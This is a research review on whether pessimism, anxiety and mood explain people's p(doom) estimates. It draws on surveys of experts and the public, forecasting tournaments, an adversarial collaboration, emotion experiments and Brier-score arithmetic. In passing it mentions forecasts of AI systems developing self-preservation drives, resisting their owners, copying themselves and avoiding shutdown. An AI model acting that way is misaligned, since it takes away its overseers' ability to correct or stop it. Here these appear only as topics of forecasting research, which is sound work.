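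Heninger thinks people should answer each specific question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then arrive at a p(doom). For AI, he lists nine such questions, including how soon human-level AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to govern AI research. He suggests choosing "doomy" or "not doomy" at random for each question and trying to imagine a future that fits. This gives 512 possible combinations. If many are plausible, it would be odd for most people to hold one of the two in which all nine answers are the same. His impression was that many people's answers are correlated, though he says he has no good evidence for this.

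Some of the answers ought to be correlated, but people disagree about which ones. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, seems to think that an early arrival of human-level AI makes a sudden leap beyond it *less* likely. Someone else may think that AI is simple to build, and so expect it to come both early and suddenly. A correlation between two answers is therefore not a sign of bias, though correlations among all nine would be more suspicious.

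Heninger quickly checked three pairs of questions from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers and found that the answers "didn't look correlated". Each pair compared a question about how soon human-level AI would arrive with another question, such as the probability of extinction through loss of control. Timing is a poor measure of gloom because enthusiasts also expect AI soon, so a general factor of doom could exist without producing a correlation in any of the three pairs. He also noted that most of the respondents don't work on AI safety and might not have a settled model of the risk.

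The pattern is much clearer among the public. In a survey for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 people in the United States how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, ranging from low-quality AI content and plagiarism to autonomous weapons, superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems (*Study Report*). All 120 pairs of concerns correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many answers, found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variance.

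The second result adds almost nothing to the first. If 16 questions all correlate with each other at 0.48, the share of variance that goes to the largest factor is

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 ≈ 0.51.

The survey found only that people who worry about one problem with AI tend to worry about the others. It did not measure personality, and it asked how concerned people were rather than how likely they thought each problem was.

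The common factor could reflect response style. All 16 questions used the same scale, from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Some people favor the top of a scale and others avoid it, which alone would make every pair of answers correlate. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a few questions about topics such as asteroids and food additives, then checking how much of the common factor remained after allowing for those answers.

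The concerns also share causes. Someone who expects AI to become much more capable has good reason to worry more about job losses, surveillance, scams and concentrated power, and distrust of the companies that build AI is a reason to worry about most of these too. But expecting rapid progress doesn't easily explain why people who worry about superintelligence also worry about low-quality content, which is a complaint that AI is bad at things. Response style, distrust and a general tendency to worry could each explain why people hold both concerns.

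More conservative participants were less worried about AI causing inequality (−0.22) and about biased AI (−0.16), but not noticeably less worried about the other 14 problems. While 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effect on society, only 35% were highly concerned about its effect on their own lives. The usual optimism questionnaire, which is mostly about the respondent's own life, may therefore be a poor guide to concern about AI.

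In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, some sceptical about AI risk and some worried. This mix partly avoids the response-style problem, because a person who agreed with everything would not look consistently gloomy. Experts who thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation 0.33) and that safety work wastes time (0.30), and they were less likely to expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation (−0.29). The correlations between "too far away" and the eight other statements had an average size of 0.24, half as large as those among the public's concerns.

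Field describes two clusters of belief, one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an uncontrollable agent. These clusters resemble a general factor of doom, but the beliefs within each are logically connected. If AI systems will never have goals of their own, then people can switch them off, and the catastrophes that depend on AI resisting its owners won't happen. An expert could hold all of these views because of one belief about how AI works, without being optimistic in general. Heninger himself allowed that a person's general sense of doom might come from thinking about one specific question.

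### Pessimism across different catastrophes

Forecasts about dangers unrelated to AI are a better test of temperament, because a belief about AI can't directly explain why someone also expects nuclear war. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters (generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts in past tournaments). They estimated the risks from AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the forecasts were "highly correlated across topics", meaning that people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks.

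This is the best evidence so far that something general affects p(doom). The announcement gives no coefficients, so it isn't clear how much of the variation in AI forecasts is shared with the other forecasts. Several explanations besides temperament are also possible.

Forecasts may differ partly because people use small numbers differently. The institute found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when it asked for odds ("1 in …") than when it asked for percentages. One tournament participant may write 1% for an event they consider extremely unlikely, while another writes 0.001%. The first will look more pessimistic about every catastrophe, though both may feel the same. A member of the institute's staff expected the wording to matter less for the experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the institute had tested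 it only on the public.

The risks themselves are also connected. AI could help someone design a pathogen, and poor cooperation between governments would make any of the three dangers harder to deal with. A forecaster can conclude from reading history that institutions are fragile, and that view, though perhaps gloomy, is a reason to raise all three estimates.

A third explanation is that the tournament combined two very different groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If experts give higher numbers on every topic, pooling the two groups makes answers correlate across topics even if they don't correlate within either group.

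Whether experts and superforecasters differ more about AI than about other threats depends on how the gap is measured. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the gap as much more pronounced for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For nuclear war, the median nuclear expert gave 0.55% and the median superforecaster gave 0.074%. The AI gap is about five times as large in percentage points, but the ratios are almost the same. The experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war.

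The similar ratios suggest that part of the disagreement over AI isn't specific to AI. Specialists may rate a danger higher than generalists do because they know more about it, or because people who consider it serious are more likely to specialize in it. Or superforecasters may give lower figures for anything that has never happened. None of these explanations requires the specialists to be pessimists by temperament.

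The tournament may also have attracted an unusual kind of expert. Of the experts who signed up, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that an expert has to be very open to odd ideas to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world, and that such people would also be more willing to accept arguments for AI risk. The commenter also expected the people most concerned about AI to be more neurotic, because neuroticism resembles a general assumption that the world is dangerous. This would explain why the most and least concerned forecasters mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run questions but not on extinction. The commenter proposed giving all participants a Big Five questionnaire, but nobody seems to have published results from one.

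### Two months of argument between sceptics and the concerned

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters barely changed their minds during the tournament. One possible reason was that they hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more support. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter.

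Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

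At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

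Temperament would need a very large effect to explain a gap like this. The gloomy woman imagined in the first section, whose temperament raised her estimate from 20% to 30%, multiplied the odds by about 1.7. The two groups' odds at the end of the project differed by a factor of about 200, equivalent to multiplying by 1.7 about ten times. Her case was invented, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The sceptics' own final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, which again suggests that people mean different things by very small numbers.

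The groups were much closer on a broader question. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad on average, at any time in the next thousand years. The table gives the median answers, so the figures for the three periods don't have to add up to the total.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
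| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

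If the sceptics' estimates for 2100 were low because they generally expect things to go well, their total should have been low too, but it was 30%. Several of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The table is therefore evidence against explaining the disagreement simply as one between cheerful and gloomy people. It is weaker evidence against denial, since someone who can't bear to think about a catastrophe might find it easier to accept one that happens after everyone they know has died.

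The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They also thought AI would change the world so much that past rates of change were a poor guide.

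One participant, under the alias Teshi, described how this affects the arithmetic. A sceptic asks what has to go wrong for humanity to die out. If four things all have to happen, each with a probability of 20% given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%.

A concerned person asks what has to go *right* for humanity to survive. If three things all have to happen, each with a probability of 90%, the probability of survival is

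0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%,

which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. These illustrative numbers produce a gap about as large as the real one, and none of the individual guesses sounds especially gloomy or cheerful. The first calculation is too low if a catastrophe could also come about in some other way, and the second is too high if humanity could survive without one of the three things. Either mistake is open to argument in a way that a person's temperament is not.

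*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on discussions of AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, also looks for the source of the dispute in its premises, which it sorts into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people with identical personalities could differ on any of these.

Most of the disagreement didn't depend on what would happen in the next few years. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. For both groups, the most informative crux was whether people they already trusted would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the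 sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate at all if several leading alignment researchers halved their p(doom).

Because so much discussion changed so little, Rosenberg and colleagues ask how far such beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and from "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and reasoning. They cite research on motivated thinking, but they didn't test for it. They also say they don't know why one person trusts theoretical arguments and another trusts past rates of change, and they list personality as a possible reason, along with knowledge of AI, professional training and social incentives. Their article in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), presents the project as an exploration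 of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed possible personality differences between the groups, though not in the traits people usually bring up. The sceptics met deadlines more often, spent longer on each question and were better at answering email, so they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. But nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and conscientiousness may have helped them earn that title through accurate forecasts without affecting their views on AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying personality in future projects.

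### Familiarity with the arguments

Field offers a different explanation, that many sceptical experts have never come across the main ideas in AI safety. He asked 111 experts what they believed and how well they knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23) or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (−0.30).

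He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but these correlations correspond to only 5% and 9% shared variance. That is more than the 2% or so that neuroticism shares with attitudes to AI in the public surveys, though the questions and samples are too different to compare properly. Familiarity barely correlated (at most 0.09) with the view that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

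The correlations may also reflect who took part more than any effect of familiarity. About ten respondents were professional safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, while the academics rated it at 3.27. If the ten were also about 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the terms than everyone else, they alone could produce a correlation of about −0.18. Safety researchers learn the terms through their work, and many of them probably chose that work because they were worried about AI risk.

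A comparison between experts and the public could give very different results depending on which experts someone surveys and what question they ask. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% gave an existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a probability of 5%.

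Field also tested his explanation more directly with a small experiment. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the passages had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a much stronger one, with a long reading list on AI risk, question sessions with specialists and weeks of discussion. By the end they could summarize the other side's arguments well, but their median estimate had risen by only 0.02 percentage points.

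## How mood and anxiety change probability judgments

Unlike the surveys, experiments on mood can show whether feelings change people's estimates of a danger, because the researcher chooses which mood to induce in each participant. But ten minutes of sadness may not affect judgment in the same way as a lifelong tendency to expect the worst.

Psychologists distinguish incidental feelings from integral ones. Incidental feelings come from something unrelated to the judgment, such as a sad film the night before. Integral feelings come from the thing a person is judging, such as the dread someone feels when reading about a reactor accident. An incidental feeling is not evidence about the risk, so if it changes an estimate, it is the kind of influence premise 2 describes. An integral feeling is harder to dismiss because the accident that caused the dread is also evidence about reactors.

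### Moods that spread to unrelated risks

In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people to estimate how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur. Those who had first read a newspaper-style report of a death gave higher estimates. The increase was about as large for risks unlike the one in the story as for similar risks, although Johnson and Tversky had expected similar risks to be affected more. A report about leukaemia, for example, raised estimates for fires about as much as estimates for other diseases. A report of a happy event lowered estimates just as broadly. A death from leukaemia is no evidence about fires, so the most likely explanation is that the stories affected estimates by changing people's mood.

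There seems to be no large preregistered replication of this experiment, although later researchers found a similar match between moods and estimates. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) reported four studies in which the match depended on the specific emotion, not just on whether it was good or bad. Sadness mainly raised estimates of how likely sad events were, and anger mainly raised estimates for infuriating ones. A low mood might therefore raise someone's estimate of a frightening event less than fear would.

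Three online experiments on AI headlines give a rough idea of whether alarm about AI spreads in the same way. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reports that more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom took part. Some saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits.

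The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, which worried people more than catastrophe did. If alarm had spread as it did in 1983, concern about those problems should have risen too, but the university reports no rise. The experiment wasn't designed to test mood, though. Headlines also give information and arguments, so the increased fear of catastrophe could be a response to what the headlines said.

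### Liking, disliking and judged risk

Feelings about a technology can also affect how risky it seems. The more beneficial people think something is, the safer they think it is, even though risk and benefit should tend to go together in the world, because people ban things that are both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people judge both from a single feeling, a shortcut it calls the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes nuclear power rates its risk as high and its benefit as low without working out either one.

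In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. About half had only five seconds for each rating, which should make them rely more on feeling and less on analysis. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings. The average was −0.12 among students with unlimited time and −0.37 among those with five seconds. For alcohol, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. But when the researchers calculated the correlation across each student's own ratings, the difference between the groups was smaller (−0.33 against −0.45).

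The second experiment tried to change the feeling directly. American students rated three technologies, read a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Those who read that nuclear power has a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph didn't mention benefits. But the paragraphs changed the intended rating in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

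*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table shows how much people changed their rating of the attribute that their paragraphs had left out.

| What people read | Other rating | Average change | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 | Down |
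| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 | Up |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 | Down |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 | Up |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who learned that a technology has little benefit didn't then consider it riskier, as the fourth had predicted. The original experiment had shown signs of the same exception, so thinking a technology has little use probably doesn't by itself make people think it is dangerous.

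The replication provides fairly strong evidence for the effect on ratings, but not for its explanation. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment measured whether feelings were the reason a change in one rating affected the other. People may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The replication did record some participants' moods, and the link between risk and benefit ratings was slightly stronger among those in a pleasant mood, whereas earlier research had found that bad moods strengthen it.

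Risk ratings also differ from probabilities because they can reflect how bad an outcome would be, how unfair it seems, or how little control people have over it. A German survey suggests that this difference matters for AI. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people about AI developments that might happen within ten years. Each person rated 15 scenarios from a pool of 71 for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value.

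Ratings of benefit and risk together accounted for over 96% of the variation in how positively people viewed the scenarios, with benefit mattering more. This roughly fits the affect heuristic. However, although people thought it likely that criminals would misuse AI and unlikely that AI would improve human relationships, their likelihood ratings across all the scenarios had little or no relation to their ratings of risk or benefit.

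This result is some evidence against the idea that disliking AI makes people assign high probabilities to bad outcomes. It isn't decisive, because it compares scenarios rather than people. Someone who dislikes AI could still rate every unpleasant scenario as more likely than an enthusiast would, and averaging over participants would hide the difference.

### Fear and anger

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fear and anger had opposite effects on judgments of risk, though both are unpleasant. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and avoided risks, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took risks, much as happy people did. The pattern appeared both in people prone to these emotions and in people whom the researchers had made afraid or angry. Lerner and Keltner had predicted this difference because fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain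 and out of one's control, whereas anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. They argued that people carry these impressions over to other judgments.

*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the three studies of emotional traits with 780 Americans. Participants compared their own chances of 23 events, such as having a heart attack or doubling their income, with those of other people of their age and gender. The fear score included the trait-anxiety form described in the first section, so the replication also shows that anxious people expect worse things to happen. Fear correlated at −0.36 with optimism about negative events (13% shared variance), which is much stronger than the correlations between neuroticism and attitudes to AI. But participants were judging their own chances, and someone who often has bad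 luck may have good reason to be anxious.

The result for anger is less clear than the usual summary suggests. Angry people were slightly less optimistic overall (−0.15). Because they also tended to be fearful, anger was associated with optimism only after Lu and colleagues held fear and happiness constant. Even then, the association held only for good events, such as winning an award. Anger and fear were both associated with pessimism about negative events, so they did not have opposite effects for the kind of event that matters in arguments about catastrophe. Fear had no detectable link to people's willingness to take risks when they chose between two responses to a pandemic, and some earlier researchers had also found no link.

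Lu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner induced the emotions. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a study of 973 Americans after the September 11th attacks, provides the best support for that experiment's findings. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether the researchers had induced the emotion or people already felt it. The sample was nationally representative and the events were disasters, so the study partly contradicts Lu and colleagues' replication. But Lerner also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check. The theory's claim that fear raises estimates of risk is more dependable than its claim that anger lowers them.

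### Good news and bad news

Moods may also affect how people respond to evidence. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) claimed in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. If so, hopeful people could stay hopeful however much they read.

Nineteen participants in a brain scanner were asked about 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. For each event, they estimated the chance that it would happen to them and then saw the average chance for someone living in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated their own chances again. Suppose someone first puts their risk of cancer at 40% and sees that the average is 30%. This is good news, and they might lower their estimate to 31%, closing nearly all of the gap. Someone who starts at 10% and sees the same average has received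 bad news, and might go up only to 14%, closing a fifth of the gap.

The real participants were less extreme but followed the same pattern. The coefficient relating the size of the gap to the revision was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad news, and it was higher for good news in all 19 people. They remembered both kinds of information equally well, so they hadn't simply forgotten the bad news. Participants with high scores on the Life Orientation Test also had weaker responses to bad news in one frontal region of the brain, though splitting 19 people into two groups leaves very few in each.

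Korn and colleagues (2014) then gave the task to people with depression, who didn't show the asymmetry. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022) carried out the first independent replication, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, and found the same difference for negative events, but their results for positive events were inconclusive. A person who revises equally after good and bad news can still be inaccurate, because they may respond far too little to both. PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* describes a study of predictions about everyday life in which depressed people became more hopeful after something good happened but easily lost that hope.

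### Whether the task creates the asymmetry

Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact. In the task, the average counts as the correct answer for each participant, but people differ from the average and often know it. Someone who doesn't smoke should expect a lower risk of lung cancer than the average person's, even after learning what the average is.

This can produce false optimism. Suppose Anna and Ben both know that they are healthier than most people, and each correctly believes that their odds of getting a certain disease are half the average person's. They differ only in what they think the average risk is, and both then learn that it is 30%.

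| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed average risk | 50% | 10% |
| First estimate of own risk | 33.3% | 5.3% |
| How the task classes the 30% | Good news, by 3.3 points | Bad news, by 24.7 points |
| Second estimate of own risk | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Size of revision | About 16 points | About 12 points |

An average risk of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Half those odds is 3 to 14, or 17.6%, so both end up with the right answer. But Anna has revised her estimate a lot after a little good news, while Ben has revised his less after a lot of bad news. A researcher using the task would conclude that people like them are biased towards optimism. If their odds were twice the average, the same correct arithmetic would make them look like pessimists.

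The task can even classify bad news as good. A woman who thinks the average risk is 20% may put her own at 40% because of her family history. If she then learns that the average is 30%, the task counts this as good news because 30% is below her estimate for herself. But the average is higher than she thought, so she should raise that estimate to about 53%.

Shah and colleagues ran simulations and five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating once they compared people with an ideal reasoner. Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the experiments were inconsistent with one another and had design flaws, and that the bias reappeared after they corrected for these.

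A more direct way to test for the artefact is to calculate how much each participant should have revised. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* (2017) compares the revisions of 27 people with those of a simulated ideal reasoner. The participants revised about one point more after good news than after bad, whereas the ideal reasoner would have revised about one point more after bad news. The artefact therefore can't explain the asymmetry in that sample. The participants also revised too little, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad, so their general reluctance to revise was larger than their bias towards good news.

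Burton and colleagues (2022) tested whether the asymmetry appears even for events that are neither good nor bad, as it should if the task itself creates it, and reported that it does. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to repeat this result. Each side has now failed to reproduce important results from the other. Given the comparison with the ideal reasoner, the asymmetry for bad events in one's own life is probably real but much smaller than the first study suggested.

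The finding about depression is also somewhat vulnerable to the criticism, even though depressed and healthy people do the same task. If depressed people tend to think their own risks are above average and healthy people tend to think theirs are below average, the arithmetic in the table shifts the two groups' results in opposite directions. However, Punit Shah, who led the 2016 critique, was one of the researchers who replicated the difference between the groups.

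Similar criticism applies to older evidence that most people are too optimistic. In many studies, participants said misfortunes were less likely to happen to them than to the average person. But if a disease strikes 5% of people, and everyone knows in advance who will get it, 95% can correctly say their risk is below average. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for such problems and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. So it would be rash to assume that the average person underestimates the chance of a disaster.

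### Estimates of something that has never happened

Most of these experiments used quick judgments about familiar events, whereas a careful estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe may take weeks of reading. The time-pressure experiment suggests that feelings matter less when people have time to think. But the same researchers expected people to rely on feelings more when a judgment is complex, and estimating the chance of an unprecedented event is very complex. Such an event also has no known average rate that could correct a first impression. Nobody knows whether having more time reduces the influence of feelings more than the complexity and the lack of an average rate increase it.

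The replication by Lu and colleagues gives little support for the idea that fear most influences estimates of ambiguous events, meaning those of middling certainty and controllability. Fear correlated with optimism at −0.33 for events that Lerner and Keltner had classed as ambiguous and at −0.36 for the others. When Lu and colleagues sorted the events by their own participants' ratings, the correlation was −0.16 for ambiguous events and −0.41 for the others. Most people would probably consider an AI catastrophe clearly uncontrollable, which would put it in the unambiguous group, where the correlation was stronger.

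Unequal updating may not apply to human extinction at all. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, asked people about risks to the population as well as to themselves. For population risks, people's prior beliefs were enough to explain the asymmetry. Human extinction is a risk to both the population and oneself, and no experiment seems to have tested such a risk.

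Even at full strength, the effect would be modest. A person might keep seeing new evidence about AI that alternately suggests a 5% and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If they close 72% of the gap between their estimate and the evidence after good news and 33% after bad, as the 2011 coefficients would imply, their estimate will end up swinging between about 6% and 9%, when it should centre on 10%. This lean towards optimism is tiny compared with the roughly 200-fold difference in odds between the sceptical and concerned groups in the previous section.

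How much a mood changes very small probabilities depends on whether it adds a fixed amount to an estimate or multiplies the odds. These experiments didn't measure this, and it can't be determined from ratings on a ten-point scale. If fear adds two percentage points to any estimate, it raises the median sceptic's final estimate almost eighteenfold, from 0.12% to 2.12%, but the median concerned participant's only from 20% to 22%. If fear instead multiplies the odds by 1.2, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 0.14% and the concerned participant's to 23%.

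Fear may also change what people do without changing the probability they state. *Risk as feelings* (2001), a review of research on emotion and risky choices, concludes that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessments of it, as Meindertsma's did for years.

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers put people in a fearful or cheerful mood by unrelated means and then asked for their p(doom). Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Half the participants could watch a frightening film about something other than technology, and then everyone could estimate the chances of an AI catastrophe and a few unrelated disasters. Including both members of the public and people who had already spent weeks on the question would show whether careful thought reduces the effect of mood on estimates.

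## What it means for a pessimist to be more accurate

If a frightening film raises everyone's estimates of disaster, those estimates may become more or less accurate, depending on how high they were before, how often disasters happen, and what "accurate" means. A person's estimates can be right on average even if they can't tell which dangers are real, and someone who can tell may still give estimates that are all too high.

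### Two forecasters in two worlds

Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the chances of 100 possible bad events, such as a factory closing or a river flooding. Neither knows much about the events, so Ann says 15% every time and Ben, the more pessimistic of the two, says 35%.

Lean is the average forecast minus the share of events that happen. If 10 of the 100 events happen, both forecasters are too gloomy, Ann by 5 points and Ben by 25. If 40 happen, both are too cheerful, Ann by 25 points and Ben by 5.

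The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the original version in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Its scores are twice as large because it counts the errors for both possible outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", separately.

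If 10% of the events happen, Ann's score is

0.1 × (1 − 0.15)² + 0.9 × 0.15² = 0.0925.

The same calculation gives the other three scores.

| | 10% of events happen | 40% of events happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (always 15%) | 0.0925 | 0.3025 |
| Ben (always 35%) | 0.1525 | 0.2425 |

Ann is more accurate in the first world and Ben in the second. To see where the ranking flips, suppose that a fraction *q* of the events happen and someone says *p* every time. Their Brier score is

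(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the person's lean squared, which Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, calls "calibration-in-the-large". The second term is the same for Ann and Ben, so the one whose number is closer to *q* is more accurate. The ranking therefore flips when *q* is 25%, halfway between 15% and 35%. Ben gives the same answers and knows just as little in both worlds, so he is more accurate in the second only because that world is worse.

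A study may find pessimists more accurate only because of which events the researchers chose. *Unrealistic Optimism*, which compares people in different countries, discusses a theory that people overestimate how often rare misfortunes happen to others and underestimate how often common ones do. This would make them look too optimistic about being struck by lightning and too pessimistic about catching a cold. In the study's data, the frequency of bad events was linked to optimism in only one group, better-off Indians, who were more optimistic about the rarer events but not pessimistic about the common ones.

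Comparing people with each other doesn't show who is right either. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* reports that depressive symptoms routinely correlate at 0.40 or more with a tendency to consider bad events relatively likely and good ones relatively unlikely. That is a strong link for this field. But Ben's forecasts are 20 points above Ann's in both worlds, and a questionnaire would record the same difference whichever of them was closer to the truth.

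### A gloomy forecaster who can tell events apart

Carla lives in the second world, where 40% of the events happen, and she can partly tell which are more likely. She forecasts 85% for one half of the events, of which 70% happen, and 25% for the other half, of which 10% happen. Her average forecast is 55%, which is 15 points too pessimistic. She scores 0.2325 on the first half and 0.1125 on the second, for an average of 0.1725.

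Someone who says 40% for everything in this world has no lean, but scores 0.24. Carla is much more accurate because she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen, an ability called discrimination. On average, she gave 77.5% to the events that happened and 40% to those that didn't.

That person is also perfectly calibrated, because the events they put at 40% happen 40% of the time. Calibration is stricter than having no lean, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If Carla had said 80% for the first half and 0% for the second, her average forecast would have been exactly right, but she would have been 10 points too high on the first half and 10 points too low on the second.

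Forecasters have long split the Brier score into parts, and Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, gives the formula as

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For forecasts that take only a few values, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how to calculate each part. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and how often those events happen. Carla is 15 points too high on both halves, so hers is 0.15² = 0.0225. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Carla's two groups are each 30 points from the overall 40%, so hers is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is the score someone would get by always stating the overall frequency, and here that score is 0.24.

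| In the world where 40% happen | Lean (points) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (always 15%) | −25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.3025 |
| Ben (always 35%) | −5 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.2425 |
| Someone who always says 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Carla (85% or 25%) | +15 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1725 |
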